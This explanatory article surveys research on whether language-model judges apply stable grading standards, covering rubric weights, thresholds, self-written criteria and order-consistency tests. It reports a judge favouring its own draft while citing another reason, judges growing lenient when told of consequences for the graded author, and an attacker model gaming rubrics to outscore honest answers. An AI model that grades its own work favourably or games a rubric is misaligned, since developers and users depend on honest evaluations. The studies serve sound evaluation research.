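# Whether language models judge their own work by stable standards

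## What it means for a model to judge by a stable standard

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. A developer gives a model, called the judge, a question and an answer, asks how good the answer is, and acts on the reply. Developers turned to model judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a simple program can check a sum but not an essay or a piece of advice. Often a model grades its own answers, which is called self-evaluation. How useful these grades are depends partly on whether the model applies the same standard each time, both to its own answers and to those written by others.

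A standard consists of criteria, weights and thresholds. A criterion is one quality that the judge looks for, such as accuracy or brevity, and a rubric is a written list of criteria. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) expect a rubric to state its criteria in plain language and to split them into independent units that another grader could check. A weight is how much a criterion counts towards the overall verdict. A threshold is how good an answer must be on a criterion to pass, so a lenient judge has low thresholds. Many judges work without a rubric. If a model is told only to pick the better answer, its criteria stay hidden in its parameters, as Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, and nobody can read off what it rewarded.

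Models now judge their own work in several settings. In Self-Refine, a method described in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a model comments on its first draft and then revises it, with no extra training. Coding systems review candidate changes to a program before anyone runs them. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a case in which rubric scores for such changes closely matched the results of real tests. Developers also rank candidate answers by score and keep the best as training examples. Some use the scores as rewards during training. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that acts as its own rubric-guided grader during training, on tasks that no simple rule can check. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) rewards a model partly for meeting criteria that the model wrote itself.

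*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, June 2023), the first systematic study of language models as judges, found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024), a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on its own judgments. It wrote four answers to each prompt, scored them out of five for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and then trained on pairs made up of its best-scored and worst-scored answers. Between the first and third versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the grader. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) described a much larger model that used its own votes as feedback on open-ended questions.

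### The scoring formula

Most rubric-based judging comes down to a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the usual form in *Rubrics as Rewards*:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, c₁ is the answer's score on the first criterion (1 if met, 0 if not) and w₁ is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights puts scores from long and short rubrics on the same scale. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which they phrased positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), got 0.9.

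The formula is still in use. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply it in *LifeSearch*, which tests research agents against 4,014 expert-written criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses a variant that allows half marks on a criterion and negative weights, and divides by the positive weights only.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a variant in which the judge receives the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential", and returns one overall grade. This version gave the strongest results overall, and they found hand-set weights brittle and hard to tune by comparison. But because the weighing happens inside the model, nobody can check whether the weights stayed the same from one answer to the next.

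A judge can apply a standard in two ways. In pointwise scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers (12 answers make 66 pairs), but that pointwise scores may miss small differences and tend to shift more when the judge model changes. In principle, the two methods should agree. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) derives the preference from the scores, so the judge prefers whichever answer has the larger weighted sum. A judge with one fixed standard therefore cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. If a judge produces such a circle, either its verdicts were noisy or part of its standard changed between comparisons.

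### Where context can enter

Context can change the score at three points in the formula while the answer stays exactly the same.

The criteria a judge uses can change from one answer to the next. Without a written rubric, a judge may credit one answer to a question for its depth and another for its brevity. This is known as situational preference.

The weights given to criteria can change, and they can decide which answer wins even when every criterion is checked correctly. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. Under equal weights, an incorrect answer beats the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing, each of which counts as much as being right. In a second example, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation, so it earns credit three times. The paper's method has a model compare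 the criteria two at a time, in both orders, and computes weights from the results. It sets the weights from the question and the rubric alone, then applies them to every candidate answer. This order matters most for stability, because a judge that chose its weights after reading the answers could choose ones that favour a particular answer.

A judge's reading of each criterion can also change, including the threshold for meeting it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured this in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* They asked ten models to mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in view, and varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning to make 60 judges in all. The judges had similar accuracy, from 92.7% to 98.3%, but made different kinds of mistakes. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the errors were cases of accepting a wrong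 answer as right, compared with 52.4% with a long, detailed prompt. The reference labels came partly from the judges' own majority vote, which probably inflates the accuracy figures but doesn't explain why most of the models became stricter with a longer prompt.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying perception, has a tidy way to describe this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses it to separate how well a judge can tell sound work from faulty work from how much evidence of a fault the judge needs before it rejects. Two judges can be equal on the first and far apart on the second. (Confusingly, the theory's name for the second quantity is "criterion". It corresponds to the threshold, and has nothing to do with the criteria in a rubric.)

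These points of entry are not fully independent. Some judges return a probability for each criterion instead of a yes or no. Suppose the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer becomes accurate, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it becomes concise. Accuracy then adds four times as much to the score as concision, even though the rubric weights them equally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that such gaps can arise even when the judge correctly separates answers that meet a criterion from those that don't.

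### A worked example

Take two drafts of an email telling a customer that a delivery will be late. Draft A explains everything and runs long. Draft B is short and leaves out the new delivery window. A judge scores each draft from 0 to 1 on three criteria, and the scores never change. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Completeness | Brevity | Courtesy | Score with weights 5, 2, 1 | Score with weights 2, 5, 1 |
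|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Draft B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

With the first set of weights, Draft A scores (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7) / 8 = 0.75 and wins. With the second set, it loses clearly. The drafts tie on courtesy, so courtesy doesn't affect which one wins. Draft A leads by 0.3 on completeness and trails by 0.5 on brevity, so it wins exactly when completeness weighs more than 5/3 times as much as brevity.

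Changing the threshold for a pass can also change the winner. If the judge uses the first set of weights but turns each score into a pass or a fail at a threshold of 0.5, Draft B passes everything and scores 1, while Draft A fails on brevity and scores 0.75. If the threshold rises to 0.65, Draft B fails on completeness and drops to 0.375, so Draft A wins with the same 0.75. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell whether the weights or the threshold had changed.

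### Which context should count

Whether a change like this is a fault depends on what caused it. Completeness deserves more weight if the customer has asked for the full details, and brevity does if the customer wrote "one line is fine". A good judge takes account of the task, the audience and the user's stated wishes, because they all change what a good answer is.

Other circumstances don't change the quality of an answer. They include the order in which two answers appear, which rival the answer is compared with, who wrote it, where it appears in the conversation, and what will happen to its author if it gets a low grade. *Context Over Content* (2026) found that telling judges about such consequences mostly made them more lenient. A judge that gives Draft A a higher grade because it wrote Draft A shows self-preference, even if it cites completeness as the reason.

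In a pairwise comparison, the judge has to read the rival answer, which may reveal a real flaw in the first answer, such as a missing step. The first answer's grade should then fall, because the judge has learned a fact about that answer. But the rival answer should not change which qualities the judge counts or how much weight it gives them.

According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge's verdict should change after an edit if and only if the correct verdict changes. Whether the correct verdict changes depends on the criterion. Making a paragraph more formal should affect a grade for tone, but not a grade for whether its claims go beyond the evidence. The size of the edit is not a reliable guide, because swapping "some" for "all" can make a sound claim false, while a complete rewrite can leave the claim unchanged.

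A fair test therefore checks both that verdicts stay the same when a standard is reworded and that they change when its meaning changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both checks in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using four small models that judged whether an AI agent had broken a written safety policy. They first reworded the policy, and three human annotators certified that its meaning had not changed. Rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed on an identical prompt. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all towards "safe", as it should. Weng and colleagues describe the judges as responding about equally strongly to real and cosmetic changes, but their headline figures seem to show a response several times larger to a real change of policy. The cosmetic effect is still too big to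 ignore when others treat the verdict as fact, although a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips from rewording.

### Stability and correctness

A judge can pass the first half of that test by never changing its verdict. Chen and colleagues, who studied judges of scientific claims, compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They ran seven judges at settings that made them steady, and the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits. But when an edit changed the correct verdict, the judges' verdicts changed only 31.9% of the time.

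The same gap appears when a judge grades the same reports repeatedly. To choose a judge for LifeSearch, Wang and colleagues had experts label 402 criteria as met or unmet, then ran 11 judge configurations three times each on the same reports. Gemini 3.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off was the most consistent, giving identical verdicts in all three runs on 99.0% of the criteria, but it was also the least accurate, at 75.62%. It therefore made the same error in all three runs on nearly a quarter of the criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high reasoning effort and default settings, was less consistent (94.5%) but more accurate (84.00%).

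Repeating a judgment does little to correct steady errors. A majority vote over three runs removes random slips, but it raised the accuracy of the judge that Wang and colleagues finally chose only from 84.25% to 84.33%. Stability is still useful, because people can correct for a steady error once they find it. It has to be measured separately from correctness, which can only be checked against an outside reference such as expert labels or a known answer.

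### The statistics

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines percent agreement as the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. This measure makes a judge look better than it is when most answers deserve the same verdict. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that passes everything scores 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Rank correlation, commonly Spearman's or Kendall's, measures how closely two gradings agree on the order of the answers. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). In LifeSearch, the judge's overall ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the human one even though the judge got about one label in six wrong, since many small errors can cancel out in a total.

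Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than differences between gradings of the same answer. A value near 1 means regrading an answer gives almost the same score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, so it doesn't depend on a pass mark. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

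That last property is useful, but it can hide leniency. If a judge adds a point to every score, its rank correlation and AUROC stay the same because the order of the answers hasn't changed, yet its pass rate may double. To detect leniency, a study has to look at the level of the scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) subtracts the true number of criteria met from the number the judge credits. It also counts separately how often the judge marks an absent element as present and a present one as absent.

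## Having the model write its own criteria, and how much they vary

Increasingly, a model writes the rubric by reading a task and listing what a good answer needs. This is another way the standard can change, because the model may look for different things in each question and may write a different rubric when given the same question again.

### How GER-Eval works

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) studied the writing of criteria and their use separately. They call their procedure GER-Eval, short for Generating Evaluation Rubrics for Evaluation.

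The model is given a short description of a task, such as summarising a news article, and writes a set of criteria, each with a name, a description and a scale. In the first of three conditions, it is given only the description. In the second, it is also given a few sample inputs, such as articles to summarise. The third adds one good and one bad output for each input, which Siro and colleagues picked using human ratings.

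The model then writes scoring instructions for each criterion. For chatbot answers, GPT-4o created a criterion called "Creativity", scored from 1 to 5. Its instructions were to check whether the answer "contributes unique or inventive ideas" and to explain the score in one sentence. Finally, a model scores outputs on one criterion at a time, giving a reason and a score. It scores them once with the instructions alone and once with sample evaluations added to the prompt.

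Siro and colleagues took 50 items from each of four datasets that come with human scores: USR (replies in open-ended dialogue), HelpSteer2 (chatbot answers), SummEval (news summaries) and SumPubMed (summaries of biomedical papers). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. These models were already old when the paper came out in February 2026, so the comparisons between conditions matter more than the absolute levels.

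Five models wrote rubrics for four datasets under three conditions, producing 60 rubrics with 356 criteria in total. Most rubrics had five to eight criteria, and many of the criteria were generic. "Relevance" appeared 55 times, "Coherence" 35 times and "Accuracy" 30 times.

Siro and colleagues had GPT-4o match each distinct criterion the models wrote to the dataset's human rubric. Between 59% and 94% of the criteria had a human counterpart, depending on the model and the condition. When they saw only the task description, the five models averaged about 91% for USR, 87% for HelpSteer2, 73% for SumPubMed and 61% for SummEval. These figures give only the share of a model's criteria that a human also listed, so a model's rubric that left out most of the human criteria could still score 100%.

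The material given to a model beforehand affected the criteria it wrote, but not in a consistent direction. Adding good and bad examples raised Llama's overlap from 73% to 94% but lowered GPT-4o's from 86% to 68%.

### Do models apply their own criteria most consistently?

Siro and colleagues conclude that they do, with human criteria second and other models' criteria last. The comparison with human criteria has a problem, though. It largely sets how well a model reproduces its own scores under its own rubric against how well it matches human scores under the human rubric, and those are different quantities. A fairer test holds the measure fixed and changes only the rubric. The paper contains the figures for this, because it reports how closely each model's scores with sample evaluations in the prompt match its scores without them, for both kinds of rubric. These are the results for dialogue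 (USR):

| | Agreement, own criteria | Agreement, human criteria | Correlation, own criteria | Correlation, human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 86% | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 | 72% | 86% | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Mixtral | 74% | 80% | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 | 79% | 86% | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Here the human criteria gave more stable scores for every model, although GPT-4o's agreement was nearly the same with both. Results on the other datasets were mixed. On SummEval, for example, correlation was higher with the model's own criteria for all five models. Across all 20 combinations of model and dataset, agreement was higher with human criteria in 14, higher with the model's own in five, and tied in one. Correlation was higher with human criteria in nine, higher with the model's own in nine, and tied in two. With 50 items per dataset, many of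 these gaps are probably noise, but there's no sign of a general advantage for criteria the model wrote itself.

### Giving one model's criteria to another

Siro and colleagues also gave rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama to the other models, using the dialogue and biomedical datasets. They used the intraclass correlation to measure how closely the models' scores agreed.

The paper reports values of about 0.7 to 0.8 for dialogue. This is accurate for Llama's five criteria, which ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, but GPT-4o's seven ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth, and only two were above 0.7. According to the abstract, GPT-4o generalises across models better than Llama, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. For biomedical summaries, every criterion from both models was below 0.2.

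Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, take this as evidence that writing a rubric once and using it with every model is a flawed method. But the human criteria didn't transfer well to biomedical summaries either. Their values ran from 0.10 to 0.31 without sample evaluations in the prompt, and from −0.01 to 0.16 with them. On dialogue, they ran from 0.55 to 0.76, much like the model-written ones. The models disagreed about biomedical summaries whether people or models had written the criteria, so the problem is probably the task. Under the human criteria, the models' scores on these summaries also correlated only weakly with the human scores (−0.09 to 0.30).

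### Writing the criteria again

GER-Eval varied the prompt, so it can't show what happens when a model writes the criteria again from the same prompt. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, using patches, which are code changes meant to fix a reported problem.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the code as it stood before the fix and writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. It has no access to the candidate patches or the accepted solution, except for the solution's length, which sets the approximate number of criteria. GPT-5.4 then checks each patch against the criteria without access to the weights, and each patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

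Gerek and colleagues had the agent write three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, using the same model, prompts and code each time. The three sets of rubrics were similar overall, averaging 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria, and the average share of weight given to each of four broad categories differed by at most 0.005. But the individual criteria differed enough that the same patch's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another.

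Some of that could have been noise in the judging, so they also judged four patches per task five times each under every draft. Scores for the same patch had a standard deviation of 0.0200 between repeated judgments under one draft and 0.0814 between drafts. Changing the draft moved the scores about four times as much as repeating the judgment.

The ranking of patches changed between drafts of the rubric, as did their scores. A stricter draft lowers the scores of all patches, which does no harm if someone only wants to rank them, but changes in the ranking do matter. Kendall's rank correlation was about 0.96 between repeated judgments with the same rubric and about 0.74 between drafts. Leaving ties aside, about 2% of pairs of patches swap places when the judge scores them again, and about 13% do when the agent writes a new rubric.

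If variation between rubric drafts is independent of variation between judgments, the choice of draft accounts for roughly 94% of the variance in a patch's score. Judging the patch five times under one rubric and averaging the scores would therefore cut the standard deviation only from about 0.083 to 0.081, while writing three rubrics and judging once under each would cut it to about 0.048. These figures are rough because the published ones are averages over tasks. A new rubric costs about 25 cents, compared with half a cent for a judgment, though all the patches for a task can share the cost of its rubrics.

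Running the judge again, the obvious way to test reliability, would also not reveal the problem to the user. Repeated judgments under one rubric had a correlation of 0.985, so the scores would seem very reliable.

Gerek and colleagues treat a rubric as a sample from all the requirements that someone who maintains the code would set. On that view, a patch's score depends partly on which requirements a draft happens to include. These differences should average out over many tasks, and they mostly did. The mean AUROC for separating patches that pass the task's tests from those that fail was 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 with the three drafts. One draft per task may well be enough for comparing whole systems, but it isn't enough for choosing between two patches of similar quality.

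### Rubrics for questions without an answer

Redrafting a rubric can also change whether it rewards honesty. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that demand a confident conclusion the supplied documents don't support. One asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, to one decimal place and without hedging. The documents report no prevention trials, so the honest answer is that they don't support any figure.

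For each task, a model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. An attacker (Claude Opus 5) reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 grades this answer and an honest answer prepared in advance. Opus 5 then checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, which lists the claims that the documents permit and rule out. The rubric writer never sees the certificate. The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one. In the ivermectin case, one rubric by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit on a criterion for "0.0%", as though a lack of trials meant a zero chance. The attacker's answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

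Across 150 of the tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. The rates also depend heavily on which model does the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks and grades, the success rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks to see how much the attack's success depended on the rubric. On 27 of the tasks, the attack succeeded against some rubrics and failed against others.

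That number depends partly on which tasks were used and how many drafts each one had. Qin and colleagues selected these tasks because attacks on them had already succeeded against at least two of three reference models. Six drafts per task also leave a lot of room for a mixed result. With three, the count was 7 for Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Haiku 4.5. Rerunning the process under identical conditions, with no new drafts, flipped 3 of 22 verdicts.

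Attacks on Opus 4.8's rubrics succeeded 63% of the time. If every draft for every task had carried that same risk, about 42 of the 45 tasks would have had mixed results. So some tasks seem to lead to bad rubrics quite reliably and others to good ones, while on many of the rest the outcome depends on the draft. Someone who draws a single rubric for such a task can't tell from the grades whether it is good or bad, and a model trained with that rubric as its reward will learn from it either way.

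### When the criteria change with the task

A good judge adapts its criteria to the task, so variation in a model's criteria is weak evidence that its standards are unstable. A model with stable standards that depend on context would write similar criteria each time it wrote a rubric for the same task, and different criteria for different tasks.

Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, found roughly this pattern. They trained small models to choose the better of two images, which an image generator had either created from a text prompt or edited according to an instruction. The judge reads the instruction, looks at both images, writes a few criteria with weights that add up to 100%, and scores each image. Kan and colleagues sampled five rubrics per case, with random variation allowed, and measured how similar the criteria were in meaning:

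| | Same instruction | Another instruction of the same type | Instruction of a different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 0.763 | 0.597 | 0.563 |
| Image editing | 0.800 | 0.651 | 0.612 |

These figures don't fit a judge that picks criteria at random or one that uses a fixed list. Either judge would have about the same similarity in every column, though the fixed list would give higher similarity throughout. But most of the drop comes from switching to a different instruction, and whether that instruction is of the same type makes a difference of only about 0.04.

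The weights of matching criteria differed by about 0.10 on average between drafts for the same instruction. Kan and colleagues call this difference small, but it is large relative to the average weight, which is only about 0.3 with three or four criteria per rubric. A typical criterion might get 0.25 in one draft and 0.35 in the next, which could change the winner between two closely matched images.

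These results are compatible with those of Gerek and colleagues. Kan and colleagues compared the criteria's wording and weights but didn't rescore the images under each draft. Their criteria were also broad, such as image quality or accuracy of the text, whereas the coding rubrics named particular functions in the program. There are fewer ways to write a broad criterion, so it should vary less. RubricRM also learned from rubrics written by a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and this presumably made RubricRM's own rubrics more uniform. When Kan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write rubrics for the same 400 image pairs, the average overlap between two models' criteria was only 0.53.

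The biggest gap in this evidence is that the judge saw both images before it wrote its criteria, and saw the same two on every redraw. The test therefore can't show whether replacing one image would have changed the judge's criteria, which is what a test for situational preference has to measure.

Rubric length is a cruder measure of how well rubrics fit the task. *Rubricon* (2026) compares rubrics on four professional and medical datasets. Those written by human experts averaged between 7.4 and 30.5 criteria, depending on the dataset, while those written by one automatic method averaged between 19.5 and 22.1. The method's prompt may explain its narrower range, but the experts evidently found that some kinds of question need four times as many checks as others.

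### Are the criteria any good?

A model could write the same bad rubric every time, so a rubric's quality has to be tested separately from its consistency. Chen and colleagues' survey cites two results on rubric quality, but its account of both differs somewhat from the original papers.

In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), judges were on average 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. The judges chose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, using no rubric, a self-written rubric, or a human one. Human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone. Judges with self-written rubrics chose correctly about 58% of the time.

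Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, favouring cases in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Most judges without a rubric scored between 40% and 50%, no better than chance. So in this study self-written rubrics were far worse than human ones but still better than no rubric. They mostly failed on requirements the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Giving the judges more computing time did little to close the gap.

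Newer judges benefit less from writing their own rubrics. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that on the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 57.9% to 60.1%. The paper's method selects criteria by how well they separate good answers from bad ones in difficult pairs. With an open-source judge, the resulting rubrics scored within 0.3 points of human rubrics, while self-written rubrics fell 24.1 points short. So people don't have to write the criteria, as long as the criteria are tested on whether they separate good answers from bad ones.

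Rubrics written by people aren't guaranteed to be good either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for long answers to research questions by how well the resulting scores agreed with human judgments. Model-written rubrics won 40% of their head-to-head comparisons, and human-written ones won 28%. A third kind, which the paper introduces, won 70%.

Gerek and colleagues also checked the coding rubrics by scoring the accepted solutions against them. On average the solutions met 81% of the weighted criteria, but 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. In some cases the solution may have fallen short or the judge may have made a mistake, but in others the rubric probably required something that the task didn't. Patches that passed the tests scored 0.87 on average if they were written like the accepted solution and 0.78 if they weren't, which suggests that some criteria described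 one particular fix rather than what any correct fix must do.

### Before or after seeing the answers

The survey's other striking result is that naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. It comes from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, and "naively" here means that the model wrote its criteria from the question alone. The paper also tried showing the model eight sample answers first, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It tested two judges on two benchmarks, JudgeBench (350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding) and PPE (about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers):

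| Accuracy | No rubric | Criteria from the question alone | Criteria after sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Criteria written from the question alone made the judge worse in every row. Letting the model see sample answers first recovered most of the loss, but the resulting judge beat one with no rubric in only one case out of four. The low scores on JudgeBench are odd, because guessing would get 50%. Ties may partly explain them, since two answers that meet exactly the same criteria get the same score and neither wins.

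The paper's remedy also relies on the sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most answers meet doesn't help distinguish them. The method then discards criteria that overlap and those that favour answers by a much weaker model. This raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20, and the best version beat using no rubric in all four comparisons, scoring 73.3% for GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

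A criterion is hard to judge from its wording, so it helps to see answers written to satisfy it. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked two models which version was better. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read only the rubrics, it chose correctly 15% to 36% of the time across three benchmarks, so it usually preferred the damaged version. When it instead compared answers written to satisfy each rubric, it chose correctly 65% to 77% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did better on all three benchmarks when it compared answers.

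However, writing criteria after seeing the answers carries the same risk as setting weights then, because the writer can pick criteria that suit a favourite. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept their annotators from seeing any answers. *OpenRubrics* (2025) instead derives its training rubrics from the contrast between an answer that people chose and one they rejected. Kan and colleagues told Gemini which image people had preferred before it wrote the rubrics for their training data. Starting from a known preference is reasonable for teaching a model what people value, but it would be a poor way to reach a new verdict, because the criteria would follow from the conclusion.

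People have the same difficulty. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool that helps users write automatic checks for a model's outputs, and noticed what they call criteria drift. Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen, so probably no one could have written those in advance.

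So some change in criteria is legitimate. A grader who notices on the tenth answer that none of them gives a source has learned something about the task, and should be able to use it even though the rubric is already written. But the grader then has to regrade the first nine answers with the new criterion. If the grader applies it only from the tenth answer onwards, or only to the tenth, the answers are not all judged by the same standard.

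A developer can get most of the benefit by having the model write its criteria from sample answers that won't be graded, then using the same rubric for every candidate answer to the question. If a later answer exposes a gap in the rubric, the developer can revise it and grade all the answers again. This keeps comparisons within a question fair, but another draft of the rubric might have produced a different ranking of the same answers.

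## Testing whether one standard holds across many comparisons

A judge with one fixed standard should rank a set of answers consistently, no matter which two it compares or which it reads first. Testers can check this without knowing which answers are best. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test called SAGE on this idea. They found a lot of inconsistency and concluded that judges change their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. Other explanations fit most of this inconsistency better.

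### The SAGE test

Feng and colleagues took 650 questions from RewardBench2, a benchmark for judges, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge compares each pair in both orders, each time picking the better answer or declaring a tie. A full run takes 650 × 15 × 2 = 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7 with a cheap model.

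The test has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, six models ranging in ability from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B wrote one answer each. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality. Graduate-level researchers who judged a sample took 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy version and 10.4 on the hard one. The hard version is also closer to training, where judges often choose between several attempts by the same model.

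### Two measures of inconsistency

Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order of the answers. It runs from 0 to 1.

Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. It counts the two presentation orders of each pair separately, so six answers give 30 verdicts.

Suppose two judges compare four answers, A to D. That makes six pairs and 12 verdicts:

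| Pair | Judge X prefers | Judge Y prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A both times | A both times |
| A and C | C both times | A both times |
| A and D | A both times | A both times |
| B and C | B both times | whichever comes first |
| B and D | B both times | whichever comes first |
| C and D | whichever comes first | whichever comes first |
| **Intra-pair instability** | 1/6 = 0.17 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
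| **Weak total order violation** | 3 | 3 |

Judge X is unstable on only one pair, C and D, but it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Making its verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D would require changing both verdicts for C over A and one of the two on C and D. No ranking requires fewer than three changes, because breaking the circle requires at least two and the unstable pair always requires one.

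Judge Y's verdicts contain no circle, and they fit the same ranking after one change to each of its three unstable pairs. So the two judges get the same violation score for different reasons.

An unstable pair needs at least one change, since no ranking can match both of its verdicts. With 15 pairs per question, the violation score is therefore at least 15 times the instability. Only the excess over this minimum comes from contradictions between different pairs.

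### How thirteen judges did

These are the results for six of the thirteen judges that Feng and colleagues tested. The last column is 15 times the instability on the hard set:

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Violation, hard | Minimum violation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 4.35 | 4.04 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 5.18 | 4.97 |
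| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.87 | 8.60 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent judge, but its verdict still changed with the order of the answers on a quarter of the hard pairs. GPT-5-Chat's verdict changed on 44%. All thirteen judges did worse on the hard set, and both measures typically about tripled. Gemini's writing style doesn't seem to be the reason. When Qwen3-235B wrote the hard answers instead, the one judge that Feng and colleagues retested was almost exactly as unstable (0.386, compared with 0.388 before).

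These judges came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones appear to be steadier. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), none of the 2026 language models had a position bias, which is a general tendency to prefer the first or second answer. They repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts. SAGE therefore probably understates how consistent current judges are, although the two studies used different material.

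Feng and colleagues also argue that a judge's consistency can serve as a proxy for its accuracy. Across the thirteen judges, instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench2, probably because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency wouldn't indicate accuracy in a judge with a steady bias, such as one that always chose the longer answer.

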